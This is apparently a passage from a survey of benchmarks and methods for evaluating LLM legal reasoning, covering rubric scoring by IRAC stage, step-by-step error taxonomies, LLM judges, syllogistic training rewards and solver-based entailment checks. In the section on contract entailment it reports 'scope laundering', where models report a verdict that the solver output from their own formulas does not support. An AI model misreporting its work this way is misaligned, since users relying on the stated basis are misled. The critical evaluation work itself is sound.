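| GPT-6 Sol | 51.6 | 35.4 | 31.3 | 32.8 | 16.3 (1 to 34) | 20.3 (6 to 36) |

The three judges voted unanimously on about 78% of the criteria that award points. micro1 also reports that each judge agreed with the majority more than 90% of the time, but this follows from the first figure. If the votes on the other 22% split two to one, each judge is in the minority about 7% of the time on average. micro1 does not report how often lawyers would have voted the same way.

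### Supplied law and researched law

The case file contains the governing law in 28 of the matters, and the model has to find it online in the other 22. Rule scores were 26 to 38 points lower in those 22, and application scores were 11 to 25 points lower. Claude Fable 5.1 stated the rule correctly about four times in five when the file contained the law and about two times in five when it didn't.

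More searching did not lead to higher scores. GPT-6 Astra made about 116 web calls per matter and Muse Spark 1.3 made 17, but their overall scores were within a point of each other.

The two groups contain different matters, so the research matters may also be harder in other ways. To check the explanation, micro1 examined 64 failures from the research matters. In most, the model never found the governing authority, which supports the view that research was the main problem. In about a fifth, however, the model found the authority and stated it correctly but misapplied it.

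### Do models spot issues better than they apply law?

micro1 concludes that every model spots issues better than it identifies the law or applies it to the facts. All eight models have their highest score in the issue column. For application, though, the interval includes zero for two of the models, and for rules it includes zero for four.

Eight results in the same direction are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all the models were graded with the same rubrics. If the issue criteria happen to be easier, every model will do better on them. There is little more than one issue criterion per assignment, and together these criteria carry 5% of the points, compared with 57% for application. A perfect issue score would raise Gemini 4 Argon's total by only about one point.

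The design doesn't ensure that the criteria for different stages are equally difficult. For the Sunday deadline, an issue criterion might ask whether the answer notices that the tenth day is a Sunday, and an application criterion might ask whether it checks that 16 March is not a legal holiday. Many good lawyers would notice the Sunday but forget to check for the holiday. If micro1 gave lawyers the same assignments and their scores fell about as much as the models' did between issue and application, the gap would reflect the difficulty of the criteria more than the models' abilities.

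The answer also depends on what counts as an issue. In LEGIT, models covered far fewer issues at the lower levels of the tree than near the top. Whether an accident was "external" is a sub-issue in LEGIT, but someone sorting criteria into IRAC stages might well put it under application. A model that recognises an insurance dispute but overlooks the externality requirement would then seem good at finding issues and poor at application in a benchmark divided by IRAC stage, but poor at finding issues in LEGIT.

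The comparison with rules is the less well supported half of micro1's conclusion. When the case file supplied the law, Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 80% on rules, higher than its 67.6% on issues across all matters. Its lower overall rule score seems to come from the matters that required research.

micro1 provides better evidence that applying law to facts is a real weakness. It traced 60 failures on criteria that depended on an image or a scanned document. In 48 of them, the model had obtained the content it needed but then misread a detail or, more often, failed to draw the legal conclusion. Many failures therefore occurred at the application stage, though this can't show that models would do better at spotting equally difficult issues.

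### Penalties and long answers

In one criminal matter, the case file contained all the relevant law on jury instructions. Models wrote that an appeal court should defer to the trial judge's refusal to give a particular instruction, when the correct standard was to decide the question afresh. The rubric deducts 30 points for this error.

The three highest-scoring models triggered about a quarter of the possible penalties, while GPT-6 Astra triggered about an eighth. micro1 infers that the leaders include more correct points without reliably excluding wrong ones. The leaders also write longer answers. The median answer is about 10,600 words for Gemini 4 Argon, 5,800 for GPT-6 Astra and 2,700 for GPT-6 Sol.

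To separate length from ability, micro1 compared answers by the same model to the same assignment. An answer twice as long scored about 3 points higher on average, but the effect was 18 points for Gemini 4 Argon and slightly negative for Claude Opus 5.5, whose longer answers lost more in penalties than they gained in coverage. Adjusting for length using the average effect shrinks the gap between Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Sol from about 19 points to 13.

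These comparisons don't show that padding an answer would raise its score, because a model may write more on attempts where it has found more to say. micro1 ran one experiment, removing the word limit for court filings. The filings became 19% longer and scores changed by less than a point. But a 19% increase is only a quarter of a doubling on a log scale, so the average effect would predict a change of less than a point anyway. A stronger test would be to request answers of half and twice the usual length.

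### Partial credit and newer models

No model met every criterion in any LegalReasonBench matter, so all of them would score zero under an all-or-nothing standard. Harvey LAB, the set of professional assignments, uses that standard, and Claude Fable 5 fully passed 14.2% of its tasks. Artificial Analysis found that the same model met 93.6% of the individual criteria. The two figures are compatible because a model with a 93.6% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would fully pass about 14% of tasks with 30 criteria each.

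micro1 has since tested seven more models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but its published analysis by stage covers only the original eight. Harvey LAB has scores for several of the newer models, though not by IRAC stage. On Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1*, a revised version that also penalises invented facts, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 15.0% and a version of it for legal work scored 20.8%.

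Vals AI, which runs Harvey LAB separately, gives GPT-6.2 Sol 12.1%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 11.7%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 11.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 5.0%. Its ranking differs sharply from micro1's. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 12.1%, is ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, at 9.2%, although Opus leads it by seven points on LegalReasonBench. The tasks and test conditions differ, but the scoring rule could also contribute. A model whose answers are excellent except for one serious mistake each would score well with partial credit, but would fail nearly every task if missing one criterion is enough to fail.

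## Searching a legal argument for broken steps

A low rubric score doesn't always show which sentence of an analysis is wrong, so some researchers check a reasoning trace step by step. They check whether each premise is correct and whether the conclusion follows. Programs called solvers can check whether the conclusion follows when the argument is in formal notation. When it is in ordinary language, a person or an LLM judge has to do both checks.

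### A taxonomy of errors

*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) used 175 multiple-choice questions from a textbook on US civil procedure. Each question comes with an explanation of the relevant law, so a model shouldn't need to recall it. The textbook also explains the right answer to each question.

In one question, Marla grows up in Montana and moves to Denver for a two-year hairdressing course. She might stay in Denver afterwards or look for work elsewhere in the West. Under the test in the question, her domicile is the state where she lives and intends to remain indefinitely. Many models choose Montana because the course lasts only two years. The textbook's answer is Colorado, because she has no definite plans to leave.

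Four students marked 120 traces from four models answering the same 30 questions. They added categories until they found no new kinds of error. Every step before the final answer counts as a premise.

| Level | Error | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Misinterpretation | The step misreads, misapplies or leaves out part of the law, the facts or the question. |
| Premise | Irrelevant premise | The argument doesn't need the step, even if it is true. |
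| Premise | Factual hallucination | The step contradicts the facts of the case or has no basis in them. |
| Conclusion | Wrong conclusion from false premises | At least one premise contains an error, and the answer is wrong. |
| Conclusion | Wrong conclusion from incomplete premises | The premises are right, but the answer is wrong. |
| Conclusion | Right conclusion from false premises | The answer is right despite an error in a premise. |
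| Conclusion | Right conclusion from incomplete premises | The answer is right, but the premises don't fully support it. |
| Conclusion | Right conclusion with hallucinated content | The model picks the right option but misstates what it says. |

"Wrong conclusion from incomplete premises" covers two defects. A model may have left out a premise, or it may have had everything it needed and drawn the wrong inference. Mishra and colleagues argue that these are the same, since a wrong answer suggests that a key premise was missing. A logician would separate them, because only the second is an error of inference.

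### A different meaning of "soundness"

Mishra and colleagues calculate two scores for each trace:

- soundness: S = (number of premises without errors) / (total number of premises);
- correctness: C = 1 if every premise is free of errors and the final answer is right, and C = 0 otherwise.

In logic, soundness is all or nothing and requires a valid argument, whereas S is a proportion that ignores the conclusion. In one of the faulty deadline analyses, the period ran to the end of Monday, the company filed on Monday, and the writer concluded that the response was late. The premises are true, so S is 1, but the argument is unsound. A true but irrelevant premise lowers S without affecting whether the argument is sound. C is closer to ordinary soundness, but it still compares the final answer with the textbook's instead of testing whether the answer follows from the premises.

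S also depends on how a grader treats errors that result from earlier ones. The writer who misdated the judge's order made four claims before the conclusion: the order was dated 3 March, the tenth day was 13 March, that day was a working day, and the period ended then. Only the third is true, so S is 1/4. If the grader counts only the mistaken date as an error, S is 3/4, but C is still 0.

The table gives the average scores for all 175 questions, in per cent. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

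| Model | Soundness (S) | Right answers | Correctness (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 73.7 | 44.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 73.8 | 72.5 | 41.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.7 | 41.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.3 | 45.1 | 13.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.3 | 37.1 | 13.1 |

Mishra and colleagues point out that much of a typical trace repeats the law and the facts from the question. Those steps are easy to get right, so they raise S. Most errors are in the few steps that add an inference, which in a legal argument are usually the subsumption steps.

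### How reliable is the automatic evaluator?

The students needed 30 to 60 minutes per trace, so GPT-4o marked the full set of 875. It uses separate prompts to check for misinterpretations, irrelevant premises and errors of any kind. To find hallucinations, it writes questions about a premise, answers them from the text of the case, and looks for contradictions. Another prompt merges the results. GPT-4o also has the textbook's explanation, which makes the task much easier than checking a new legal argument.

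Mishra and colleagues report that GPT-4o identified 84% to 91% of the premise errors that the students had marked, depending on the model that wrote the trace. Their counts add up to 115 of 132 errors. GPT-4o also flagged 44 of the 405 premises in which the students had found nothing wrong, so roughly a quarter of its flags were wrong.

False alarms matter more for C than for S, because a single one reduces C to zero. For GPT-4-turbo, the evaluator rejected 4 of the 16 conclusions that the students had passed. Under the students' marks, that model had 60% right answers and a C of 50%, a gap of 10 points, compared with 31 in the table. The gap in the table is probably too large, though the students' figures cover only 30 questions.

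GPT-4o seems to have raised a false alarm in Marla's case. In one trace, the model being tested described her intentions as "somewhat ambiguous", listed her possible plans accurately, and reached the right answer. GPT-4o marked the description as a misinterpretation, even though Mishra and colleagues also call her plans "ambiguous". It classed the whole trace as a right conclusion from false premises.

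This category was the most common error at the conclusion for GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, and Mishra and colleagues suggest that these models may rely on patterns from similar examples in their training. That is possible, but a false alarm in a good trace would also be counted in this category. The results also depend heavily on the evaluator. When Gemini 1.5 Flash replaced GPT-4o, the system still found 78% of the errors in Mistral-7B's traces but recognised only 21% of the correct steps.

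The taxonomy was more useful for describing errors than for preventing them. When Mishra and colleagues gave two models its definitions in advance, accuracy rose by at most four percentage points, and it fell in two of the eight comparisons.

### Validity is the easier check

Strong models are very good at judging whether a short syllogism is valid. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) asked 14 models whether the conclusion followed in each of 160 syllogisms, none of them legal. Six models were right more than 95% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6%.

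One valid example is "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk." A model that accepts this argument has judged its form correctly but has learned nothing about whales. The same model ought to accept the analysis that moves a Sunday deadline back to Friday, since the conclusion that the filing was late follows from that rule. To reject the analysis, the model has to know that the rule applies only to periods counted backwards. Half of the 160 syllogisms use invented words such as "blargs", which is a fair way to test validity because validity doesn't depend on what the words mean, but invented words can't be used to test whether a legal premise is true.

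Twelve of the 14 models did better when the logic agreed with common sense, and the average difference across all 14 was 10.8 percentage points. For the four best models, the difference was less than two points. This bias could affect legal grading, because a grading model that can identify the right outcome may accept a bad argument for it too easily.

Poddar and colleagues also conclude that the top models struggle to judge whether a conclusion is believable, because the models' answers matched the believability labels only about 52% of the time. This is almost no evidence about whether the models can recognise a false statement, because the prompt asked about validity. The validity and believability labels agree on 82 of the 160 items, so a model that judged validity perfectly would match 51% of the believability labels.

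### SyLeR

Syllogisms can also be used to train models. *An Explicit Syllogistic Legal Reasoning Framework for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents SyLeR, a method that trains models to answer legal questions with a labelled major premise, minor premise and conclusion.

For Chinese law, a search program finds the statute closest to the user's question and then the three closest cases linked to that statute. The major premise summarises these four documents, and the minor premise comes from the facts in the question. In the first stage of training, GPT-4o writes ten syllogisms for each training question, working backwards from the known answer, and the model learns to imitate them. In the second stage, the model writes its own syllogisms and receives a reward for each one.

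A response without the three parts gets a reward of 0. Otherwise the reward is

r = ½ sim(M, L) + ½ sim(M, C) + sim(m, x) + ROUGE(a, y).

Here M is the major premise, L the statute, m the minor premise, x the question, a the model's conclusion and y the reference answer. The term sim(M, C) is the average similarity between the major premise and the three cases. These similarities are cosines between embeddings, as when MSLR matches fields. ROUGE measures how many words and word sequences two texts share.

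This formula does not test whether the conclusion follows from the premises. A model could get full marks for the minor premise by copying the question. If the search returns the wrong statute, the reward is higher for a major premise that resembles it. For the Sunday deadline, "the response is late" and "the response is on time" share at least half their words, so the formula would give partial credit for the opposite conclusion.

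SyLeR still scored higher than the alternatives on measures of how closely an answer resembles a reference answer. Zhang and colleagues applied it to Qwen2-7B, a small open model, and tested it on questions from China's legal qualification exam and from the public. On ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest shared sequence of words, it scored 29.6 on the exam questions and 21.1 on the public's. The best competing systems scored 27.1 and 18.5. Without the rewards for the two premises, SyLeR's scores fell to 27.5 and 19.8. It also scored highest on a set of French questions.

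Three law graduate students gave more direct evidence on the reasoning by rating answers to 50 questions from the public on a scale of 1 to 5. They judged logic by whether the reasoning was clear and free of contradictions or gaps. SyLeR averaged 4.59 for logic, compared with 4.26 for a model trained on ordinary reasoning traces and 3.76 for one trained on answers alone. Zhang and colleagues hid the names of the methods, but the labels "major premise" and "minor premise" would have made SyLeR's answers easy to recognise. The other two models also had no reinforcement learning, so SyLeR's higher rating could come from the extra training as well as from the syllogistic form.

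A legal answer can have all three parts of a syllogism and still be invalid. In one example, a worker who has resigned asks whether she can sue her former employer for three years of unpaid social insurance. In the shortened answer that Zhang and colleagues print, the major premise is the employer's duty to pay, and the conclusion is that she can complain, negotiate or go to arbitration. That conclusion also needs a premise about the remedies for breach of the duty.

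### Syllogistic rigour in appeal judgments

*AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores reasoning in a longer document. The benchmark contains 7,351 Chinese cases that went to appeal. A model receives the first court's judgment and any new facts, and must write the appeal court's judgment. DeepSeek-V3.2 grades that judgment from 0 to 5 on the outcome, the facts, the use of statutes, and "logical reasoning", which Yang and colleagues describe as syllogistic rigour about the grounds of appeal.

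The rubric for logical reasoning has these levels:

- 0–1: the reasoning is incoherent or ignores the appellant's complaints;
- 2–3: the judgment applies law to facts mechanically, without comparing the two stages of the case;
- 4: it explains why the first judgment was wrong;
- 5: it also makes a watertight argument like that of a human judge.

Suppose a trial court misdated the order and so rejected the company's response as late. An appeal judgment that correctly counted ten days from 5 March, applied the rule on Sundays and found the filing timely would contain a sound syllogism, but it would score only 2 or 3 unless it also identified the trial court's mistake about the date. It is reasonable to expect this of an appeal court, but it means the score measures more than syllogistic rigour. The rubric is also hard to apply when the first judgment was right, as it was in half of the 1,000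 test cases.

The highest logic score was 2.62, from a system in which four copies of Qwen3-235B split the work of identifying the issues, searching for law, predicting the outcome and writing the judgment. The same model working alone scored 2.29. Yang and colleagues credit the division of labour with improving logical consistency, but their repeated runs with the smaller Qwen3-30B support this only weakly. Over three runs, its logic score averaged 2.14 with four copies and 2.09 with one, and the lowest score came from a run with four copies.

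Four legal experts checked the grading on 50 cases. Their logic scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with DeepSeek's, well above the 0.45 for facts. This is good evidence that DeepSeek can tell stronger from weaker reasoning under this rubric. But a rank correlation doesn't test whether DeepSeek's scores are too high or too low overall, and Yang and colleagues don't report how well the experts agreed with each other. DeepSeek also gave all four scores in one response, so its assessment of the outcome may have affected its logic score.

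### Rating the reasoning apart from the prediction

In their study of free-expression cases, Raina and colleagues kept the ratings of GPT-5.4's reasoning separate from its prediction of the outcome. The law students and the LLM judges scored completeness and recorded whether the model had addressed each of the Court's four questions.

GPT-5.4 usually addressed all four questions even when the prompt didn't list them. It most often left out whether the interference was lawful, which the students found missing from about 10% of the answers written without guidance. The students saw the most serious weaknesses in the answers to the last question, whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society. This question involves weighing interests, which Alexy distinguishes from subsumption, and a model can discuss it at length without weighing them.

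Across 60 answers, the students' ratings of how complete the reasoning was barely correlated with whether the prediction was correct (0.08). Completeness averaged 4.27 for answers with correct predictions and 4.20 for the rest. Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor proxy for the quality of reasoning.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The students' scores were too noisy to correlate strongly with anything. With 60 answers, the result is also compatible with a true correlation of about 0.3. The ratings measured completeness, so an answer that discussed every question fully could be rated highly even if its conclusion didn't follow.

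The expert prompt itself contains a broken step. As printed, it reverses the law by telling the model to predict a violation if the interference can be defended as necessary, and no violation if it can't. If GPT-5.4 had followed this instruction, its predictions would have contradicted its analysis in every case that reached the last question. It was right in 77% of cases, so it probably applied the correct rule anyway, unless the mistake is only in the printed version.

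OpenAI does not release GPT-5.4's internal reasoning, which averaged 1,700 to 3,600 tokens (short pieces of text), depending on the prompt. The students could therefore judge the written justification but not whether it faithfully reflected the steps the model took before it wrote its answer.

### Can LLM judges find a broken or missing step?

Researchers can measure how well LLM judges find errors by breaking good arguments on purpose. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, did this with 450 mathematics solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. In one test they replaced a step from the middle of each solution with a plausible one that didn't follow. In another they deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps.

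They call both tests measures of "faithfulness", but neither measures whether a model's answer depended on its stated reasons. The test with replaced steps measures whether judges notice invalid inferences, and the test with deleted steps measures whether they notice gaps.

The table gives the results for the replaced steps, in per cent. In the first two columns, the judge saw a single step and everything before it. In the last three, it saw the whole solution and had to locate the error.

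| Judge | Broken step flagged | Good step flagged | Broken solution flagged | Broken step located | Good solution flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 | 89.3 | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 88.4 | 55.8 | 49.3 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 | 94.2 | 68.0 | 40.4 |

The false alarms in the last column would be a serious problem in practice. If one argument in ten contained a broken step, o4-mini would correctly flag about 9 of every 100 arguments and wrongly flag 36, so four out of five alarms would be false. Checking one step at a time works much better, which supports the step-by-step design of Mishra and colleagues' evaluator.

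The judges were worse at noticing gaps. With 70% of the middle steps deleted, they still gave the solutions an average of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4 for completeness, while the reference scores averaged 2.2. GPT-4.1 produced the reference scores with access to the deleted steps, so they are not a human standard, but all three judges scored completeness too high at every level of deletion.

These results come from mathematics and could be too optimistic or too pessimistic for law. The broken steps that o4-mini caught contained many more mathematical symbols than the ones it missed, and legal arguments consist almost entirely of words. However, the judges date from 2025, and newer models are much stronger at mathematics. The judges also had no expert answer to compare with, unlike GPT-4o in the civil-procedure study. Mittal and Arike used only one prompt for each task, and a better prompt might reduce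 the false alarms.

### The Sunday deadline, step by step

The table shows what two checks would find in the five faulty deadline analyses if the checker made no mistakes. The step check comes from the civil-procedure study, in which the checker has an expert's answer. The last row adds the argument "The tenth day was a Sunday, so the Monday filing is on time", which leaves out the rule.

| Analysis | Validity check | Step check with an expert's answer |
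|---|---|---|
| Missed issue | Misses the error | Finds a misinterpretation, because the analysis leaves out the rule on Sundays |
| Wrong rule | Misses the error | Finds a misinterpretation |
| Misread fact | Misses the error | Finds a factual hallucination |
| Conclusion that does not follow | Finds the error | Finds a wrong conclusion from incomplete premises |
| Right conclusion by a wrong rule | Misses the error | Finds a right conclusion from false premises |
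| Right conclusion with the rule left out | Finds the gap, unless the checker supplies the rule | Misses the gap |

The misread date is the premise error that takes the least legal knowledge to catch. The checker only has to look in the file for the date of the judge's order. The wrong rules are harder to catch, because without the expert's answer the checker has to know the current Rule 6.

SyLeR's reward would also be unreliable for the outdated analysis. The analysis reaches the same conclusion as the reference answer, and its major premise, a rule about counting days in short periods, would probably resemble the current rule's text. If the search program returned the old version of Rule 6, the outdated analysis might even get the higher reward. A reader who, like the law students, compared each analysis with a full expert assessment would be more likely to notice that the first writer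 never discussed the Sunday.

The step check misses the gap in the last row because Mishra and colleagues' evaluator can't distinguish between complete and incomplete premises when the conclusion is right. This argument therefore gets full marks for both soundness and correctness. They acknowledge this limitation but consider it minor because the students found only one such case in 120 traces. It may matter more in lawyers' own writing, where unstated premises are common.

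## Translating legal arguments into formal logic

Anyone who translates law for a program that derives conclusions from formal rules has to write down every premise, because the program can't fill in a missing one, as a human reader or an LLM judge may do without noticing. Researchers were translating law this way long before language models existed.

### From the British Nationality Act to tax law

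Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated much of the British Nationality Act 1981 into the kind of logic behind Prolog, a programming language. Under section 1(1), a child born in the UK after the Act took effect is a British citizen if either parent was then a citizen or settled in the country. In symbols, for a child x born on day y:

BornInUK(x) ∧ BornOn(x, y) ∧ y ≥ start ∧ ParentQualifies(x, y) → Citizen(x, y)

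To apply the rule, the program works backwards from the conclusion to the conditions and asks the user for facts it can't derive. Sergot and colleagues left vague terms undefined. Their simplest way to handle these terms was to have the program give a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." A person still had to decide whether Peter's character was good enough, which is the subsumption step.

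The Act leaves out some premises. It does not state when a child becomes a citizen under section 1(1), so the researchers assumed that this happens at birth. The rule for abandoned babies was harder to translate. The Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK has a qualifying birthplace and parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it, a convention called negation as failure. This works well for most exceptions, but if nobody knows who the parents are, the program can't prove that either qualified, so it concludes that neither did and wrongly denies the baby citizenship. The researchers avoided this by asking the user directly for negative facts about the parents.

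*A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) uses the same approach to build a test for language models. The dataset, SARA, has nine simplified sections of the US tax code and 376 invented cases. In 276 cases the question is whether a provision applies, and in the other 100 it is how much tax someone owes. The researchers translated the statutes and cases into Prolog by hand, and had to add facts that the statutes leave out, such as that a marriage ends when a spouse dies. The resulting program answers every question correctly.

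### How a solver tests entailment

Many recent studies use a solver such as Z3, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true. Let P be the premises and H a hypothesis that might follow from them.

- P entails H if no values satisfy "P and not H".
- P contradicts H if no values satisfy "P and H".
- Otherwise, H is neutral: the premises leave it open.

If the premises P contradict each other, no values satisfy them, so they entail every hypothesis. A careful check therefore first confirms that some values satisfy P alone.

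Formalizing the Sunday deadline requires four premises. Let the numbers 1 to 31 stand for the days of March 2026. Let d be the last day for filing and f the day the company filed, and let Off(k) mean that day k is a weekend day or a legal holiday.

1. The tenth day after the order is 5 + 10 = 15.
2. d is the first day from day 15 onwards for which Off is false.
3. f = 16.
4. Off(15) is true.

The hypothesis is that the response was on time, written f ≤ d. To test it, the solver searches for values that satisfy the premises and make d less than 16. Premise 2 requires d to be at least 15, so d would have to be 15. But then Off(15) would have to be false, and premise 4 makes it true. No values work, so the premises entail that the response was on time.

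Premise 4 comes from the calendar, and a lawyer might well leave it unstated. Without it, the solver can make the filing a day late by setting Off(15) to false and d to 15, or timely by setting Off(15) to true and d to 16. The hypothesis therefore becomes neutral, although the law and the dates are the same.

The premises leave out whether Monday, 16 March is a legal holiday. A grader might want a writer to check this, but the conclusion does not depend on it. If Monday were a holiday, the period would run to Tuesday and a Monday filing would still be on time. A solver is useful for finding which premises an argument needs.

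It is less suited to defeasible rules. Adding the fact that the order set a fixed date would not remove the conclusion that the Monday filing was on time. The translator has to write the exception for fixed dates into premise 2, so a forgotten exception has no effect.

### Contract clauses under strict entailment

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) applied the solver's definition of entailment to real contracts. The researchers used ContractNLI, a dataset that pairs text from 607 non-disclosure agreements with statements the text may support. The original labels reflect how people interpret the text. The researchers relabelled a subset according to whether each statement follows without any further assumption.

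For example, one clause allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. It is paired with the statement that the recipient may not use the information for any purpose not stated in the agreement. Wang and colleagues label the statement neutral, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure.

Under the strict definition, 71 items moved from entailment to neutral and 18 from contradiction to neutral, while only 18 moved out of neutral. The paper gives three sizes for the dataset. The text refers to 400 relabelled examples, but the label totals published alongside the changes add up to 500 (153 entailments, 52 contradictions and 295 neutral items). If the changes cover those same 500 items, 210 were originally entailments, and about a third of those became neutral. The researchers then added modified statements that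 supply a missing assumption, bringing the total to 610. The accuracy figures appear to cover all 610, since always answering "neutral" would score 48% and 295 is 48% of 610.

Two annotators agreed on 81.0% of labels, with a kappa of 0.627, and a logician settled the rest. Wang and colleagues do not say how many items this comparison covered. Most disagreements were between entailment and neutral, so even annotators applying a strict definition often differed over whether a statement needed an extra assumption.

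The researchers tested five models with four methods. The simple prompt contains the annotators' guidelines. The structured prompt has the same instructions as the formal methods but asks only for a label. In the two formal methods, the model translates the clause and the statement into logic and writes out any background assumptions. The model then classifies the formulas itself in one method, and Z3 classifies them in the other. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

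| Model | Simple prompt | Structured prompt | Model classifies formulas | Z3 classifies formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 62.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 58.8 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 61.5 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy. It did for Claude, whichever way the formulas are classified, but the other results are mixed. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did best with the simple prompt, and using Z3 lowered the scores of every model except Claude.

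The Claude result is also uncertain. The paper's breakdown of errors by type adds up to only 12% of items for Claude with Z3, which would mean 88% accuracy. Claude scored 83.0% when it classified the formulas itself, so if the breakdown is right, the solver was Claude's best method.

The breakdown shows that the methods lead to different kinds of errors. Claude mistook neutral items for entailments in 20.3% of the sample with the simple prompt, but in only 3.9% with Z3. DeepSeek with Z3 mostly made the opposite error, mistaking entailments for neutral items in 21.5% of the sample because the formulas lacked a needed premise.

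### Three ways the formal methods failed

Wang and colleagues call the most common failure "scope laundering". The prompt tells the model to run the solver and report the result, but the model reports an entailment or a contradiction when running Z3 on the formulas shows that the statement is neutral. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen when invalid inputs are excluded.

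A mismatch between the formulas and the verdict is a serious problem for anyone who relies on such output, because readers would assume that the verdict came from the formulas. But the rates only count mismatches, which have more than one possible cause. The model may have ignored its formulas and judged the clause informally, as the researchers believe, or it may have tried to work through them and made a mistake. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to change the formulas and see whether the answer changes.

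In "implicit constraint blindness", Z3 correctly finds an entailment or contradiction that the model misses. This was much rarer, at 0.7% for GPT-OSS and 4.4% for Claude.

The remaining type is faulty code, such as mismatched data types and malformed quantifiers. The models had three attempts to repair their programs. After that, none of Claude's programs were invalid, compared with 23.6% of DeepSeek's and 28.7% of Llama's. The paper's text gives Claude's rate of code errors as 25.5%, but its results list that number as Claude's share of wrong classifications. Invalid programs seem to count as wrong answers for DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Qwen. Excluding them would raise DeepSeek's accuracy with Z3 from 45.3% to about 59%, still below its score with the simple prompt.

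### Is strict entailment too strict for law?

Lawyers routinely rely on unwritten assumptions. Wang and colleagues mention that people normally read a contractual duty as excluding illegal conduct, even if this isn't written in the contract. A model that makes this assumption is reading the contract properly, but it can lose marks for it under strict entailment.

Some of the labels seem too strict, even by a logician's standards. One clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form" in which someone discloses or records it. Wang and colleagues hold that the clause does not entail that confidential information may include spoken information. But speaking is a way of disclosing information, which follows more from the meaning of the words than from any fact about the parties.

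The standard is also hard to apply consistently. Another clause requires the recipient to return all tangible information on request and to confirm the destruction of electronic copies. Wang and colleagues say this clause is contradicted by the statement that the recipient may keep some of the information. That is a sensible reading, but a solver can reach it only with the added premise that someone who returns something no longer keeps it. Wang and colleagues therefore accept an unstated premise about returning documents, even though they reject one about speech.

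A low score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model reads contracts badly. Strict entailment is more useful for finding an argument's unstated premises. Wang and colleagues suggest that a solver could find the smallest set of extra premises needed to turn a neutral result into an entailment or a contradiction, and show it to a lawyer. For the Sunday deadline, the missing premise is that 15 March is a weekend day or holiday, which anyone can confirm. A judge would have to decide the one missing from Dana's case, that a bicycle is a vehicle. They haven't tested the idea, but it would spare lawyers from listing all their background assumptions in advance.

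### Nested exceptions

Solvers have a clearer advantage when the rules are explicit and the hard part is combining them. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested this with exceptions that have their own exceptions. All three authors are affiliated with Aethis, which has a commercial interest in the result because its solver-based product competes with the language models in the study.

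The benchmark has 225 scenarios. Of these, 99 concern two requirements for British citizenship, 68 concern an invented statute on spacecraft crews, and 58 concern an invented insurance policy for construction projects. The models received the rules and a list of labelled facts, so they didn't have to find the law or interpret a story.

Under the spacecraft statute, crew members need 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions. Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless of age or mission. If Q means that a person has the hours and the licence, S that the person is at least 60, O that the mission is orbital and V that the person has 1,000 hours, the requirement is met when

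Q ∨ (S ∧ ¬O) ∨ V.

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence therefore qualifies through V. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this applicant every time in March 2026. It answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios correctly, and when Simpson and colleagues ran the seven failures ten times each, it failed all 70 attempts. Random variation between runs can't explain that, and a majority vote would not have helped. Still, the 70 attempts cover only seven questions, and the researchers wrote 20 of the 68 scenarios after seeing where models failed.

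In all seven errors, the model rejected an applicant who qualified. With a new prompt to consider each exemption independently, it wrongly rejected four applicants instead of seven but wrongly accepted 20, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%.

In April, most of the failures had disappeared. With the same prompt and under the same model name, Opus 4.6 answered 67 of the 68 scenarios correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got slightly worse, dropping from 62 to 60. GPT-5.4 had missed two of the 58 insurance scenarios in March, but in April it got all of them right, along with 16 new ones. Simpson and colleagues attribute this to unannounced changes in the models. If they are right, a company that tests a model in March can't assume it is using the same system in April.

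However, faults in a test program can produce similar changes. The researchers withdrew an earlier finding that GPT-5.4 got only 7 of 11 insurance scenarios right at low reasoning effort, because it got all 11 right when they repeated the test. They think the original result probably came from an error in their set-up.

The Aethis system scored 100% throughout, but the answer key consists of formal rules that the researchers wrote and the system executes. If they had misread the insurance policy, the answer key would contain the same mistake and the system would still score 100%. A non-lawyer wrote the insurance scenarios, and no insurance specialist has checked them.

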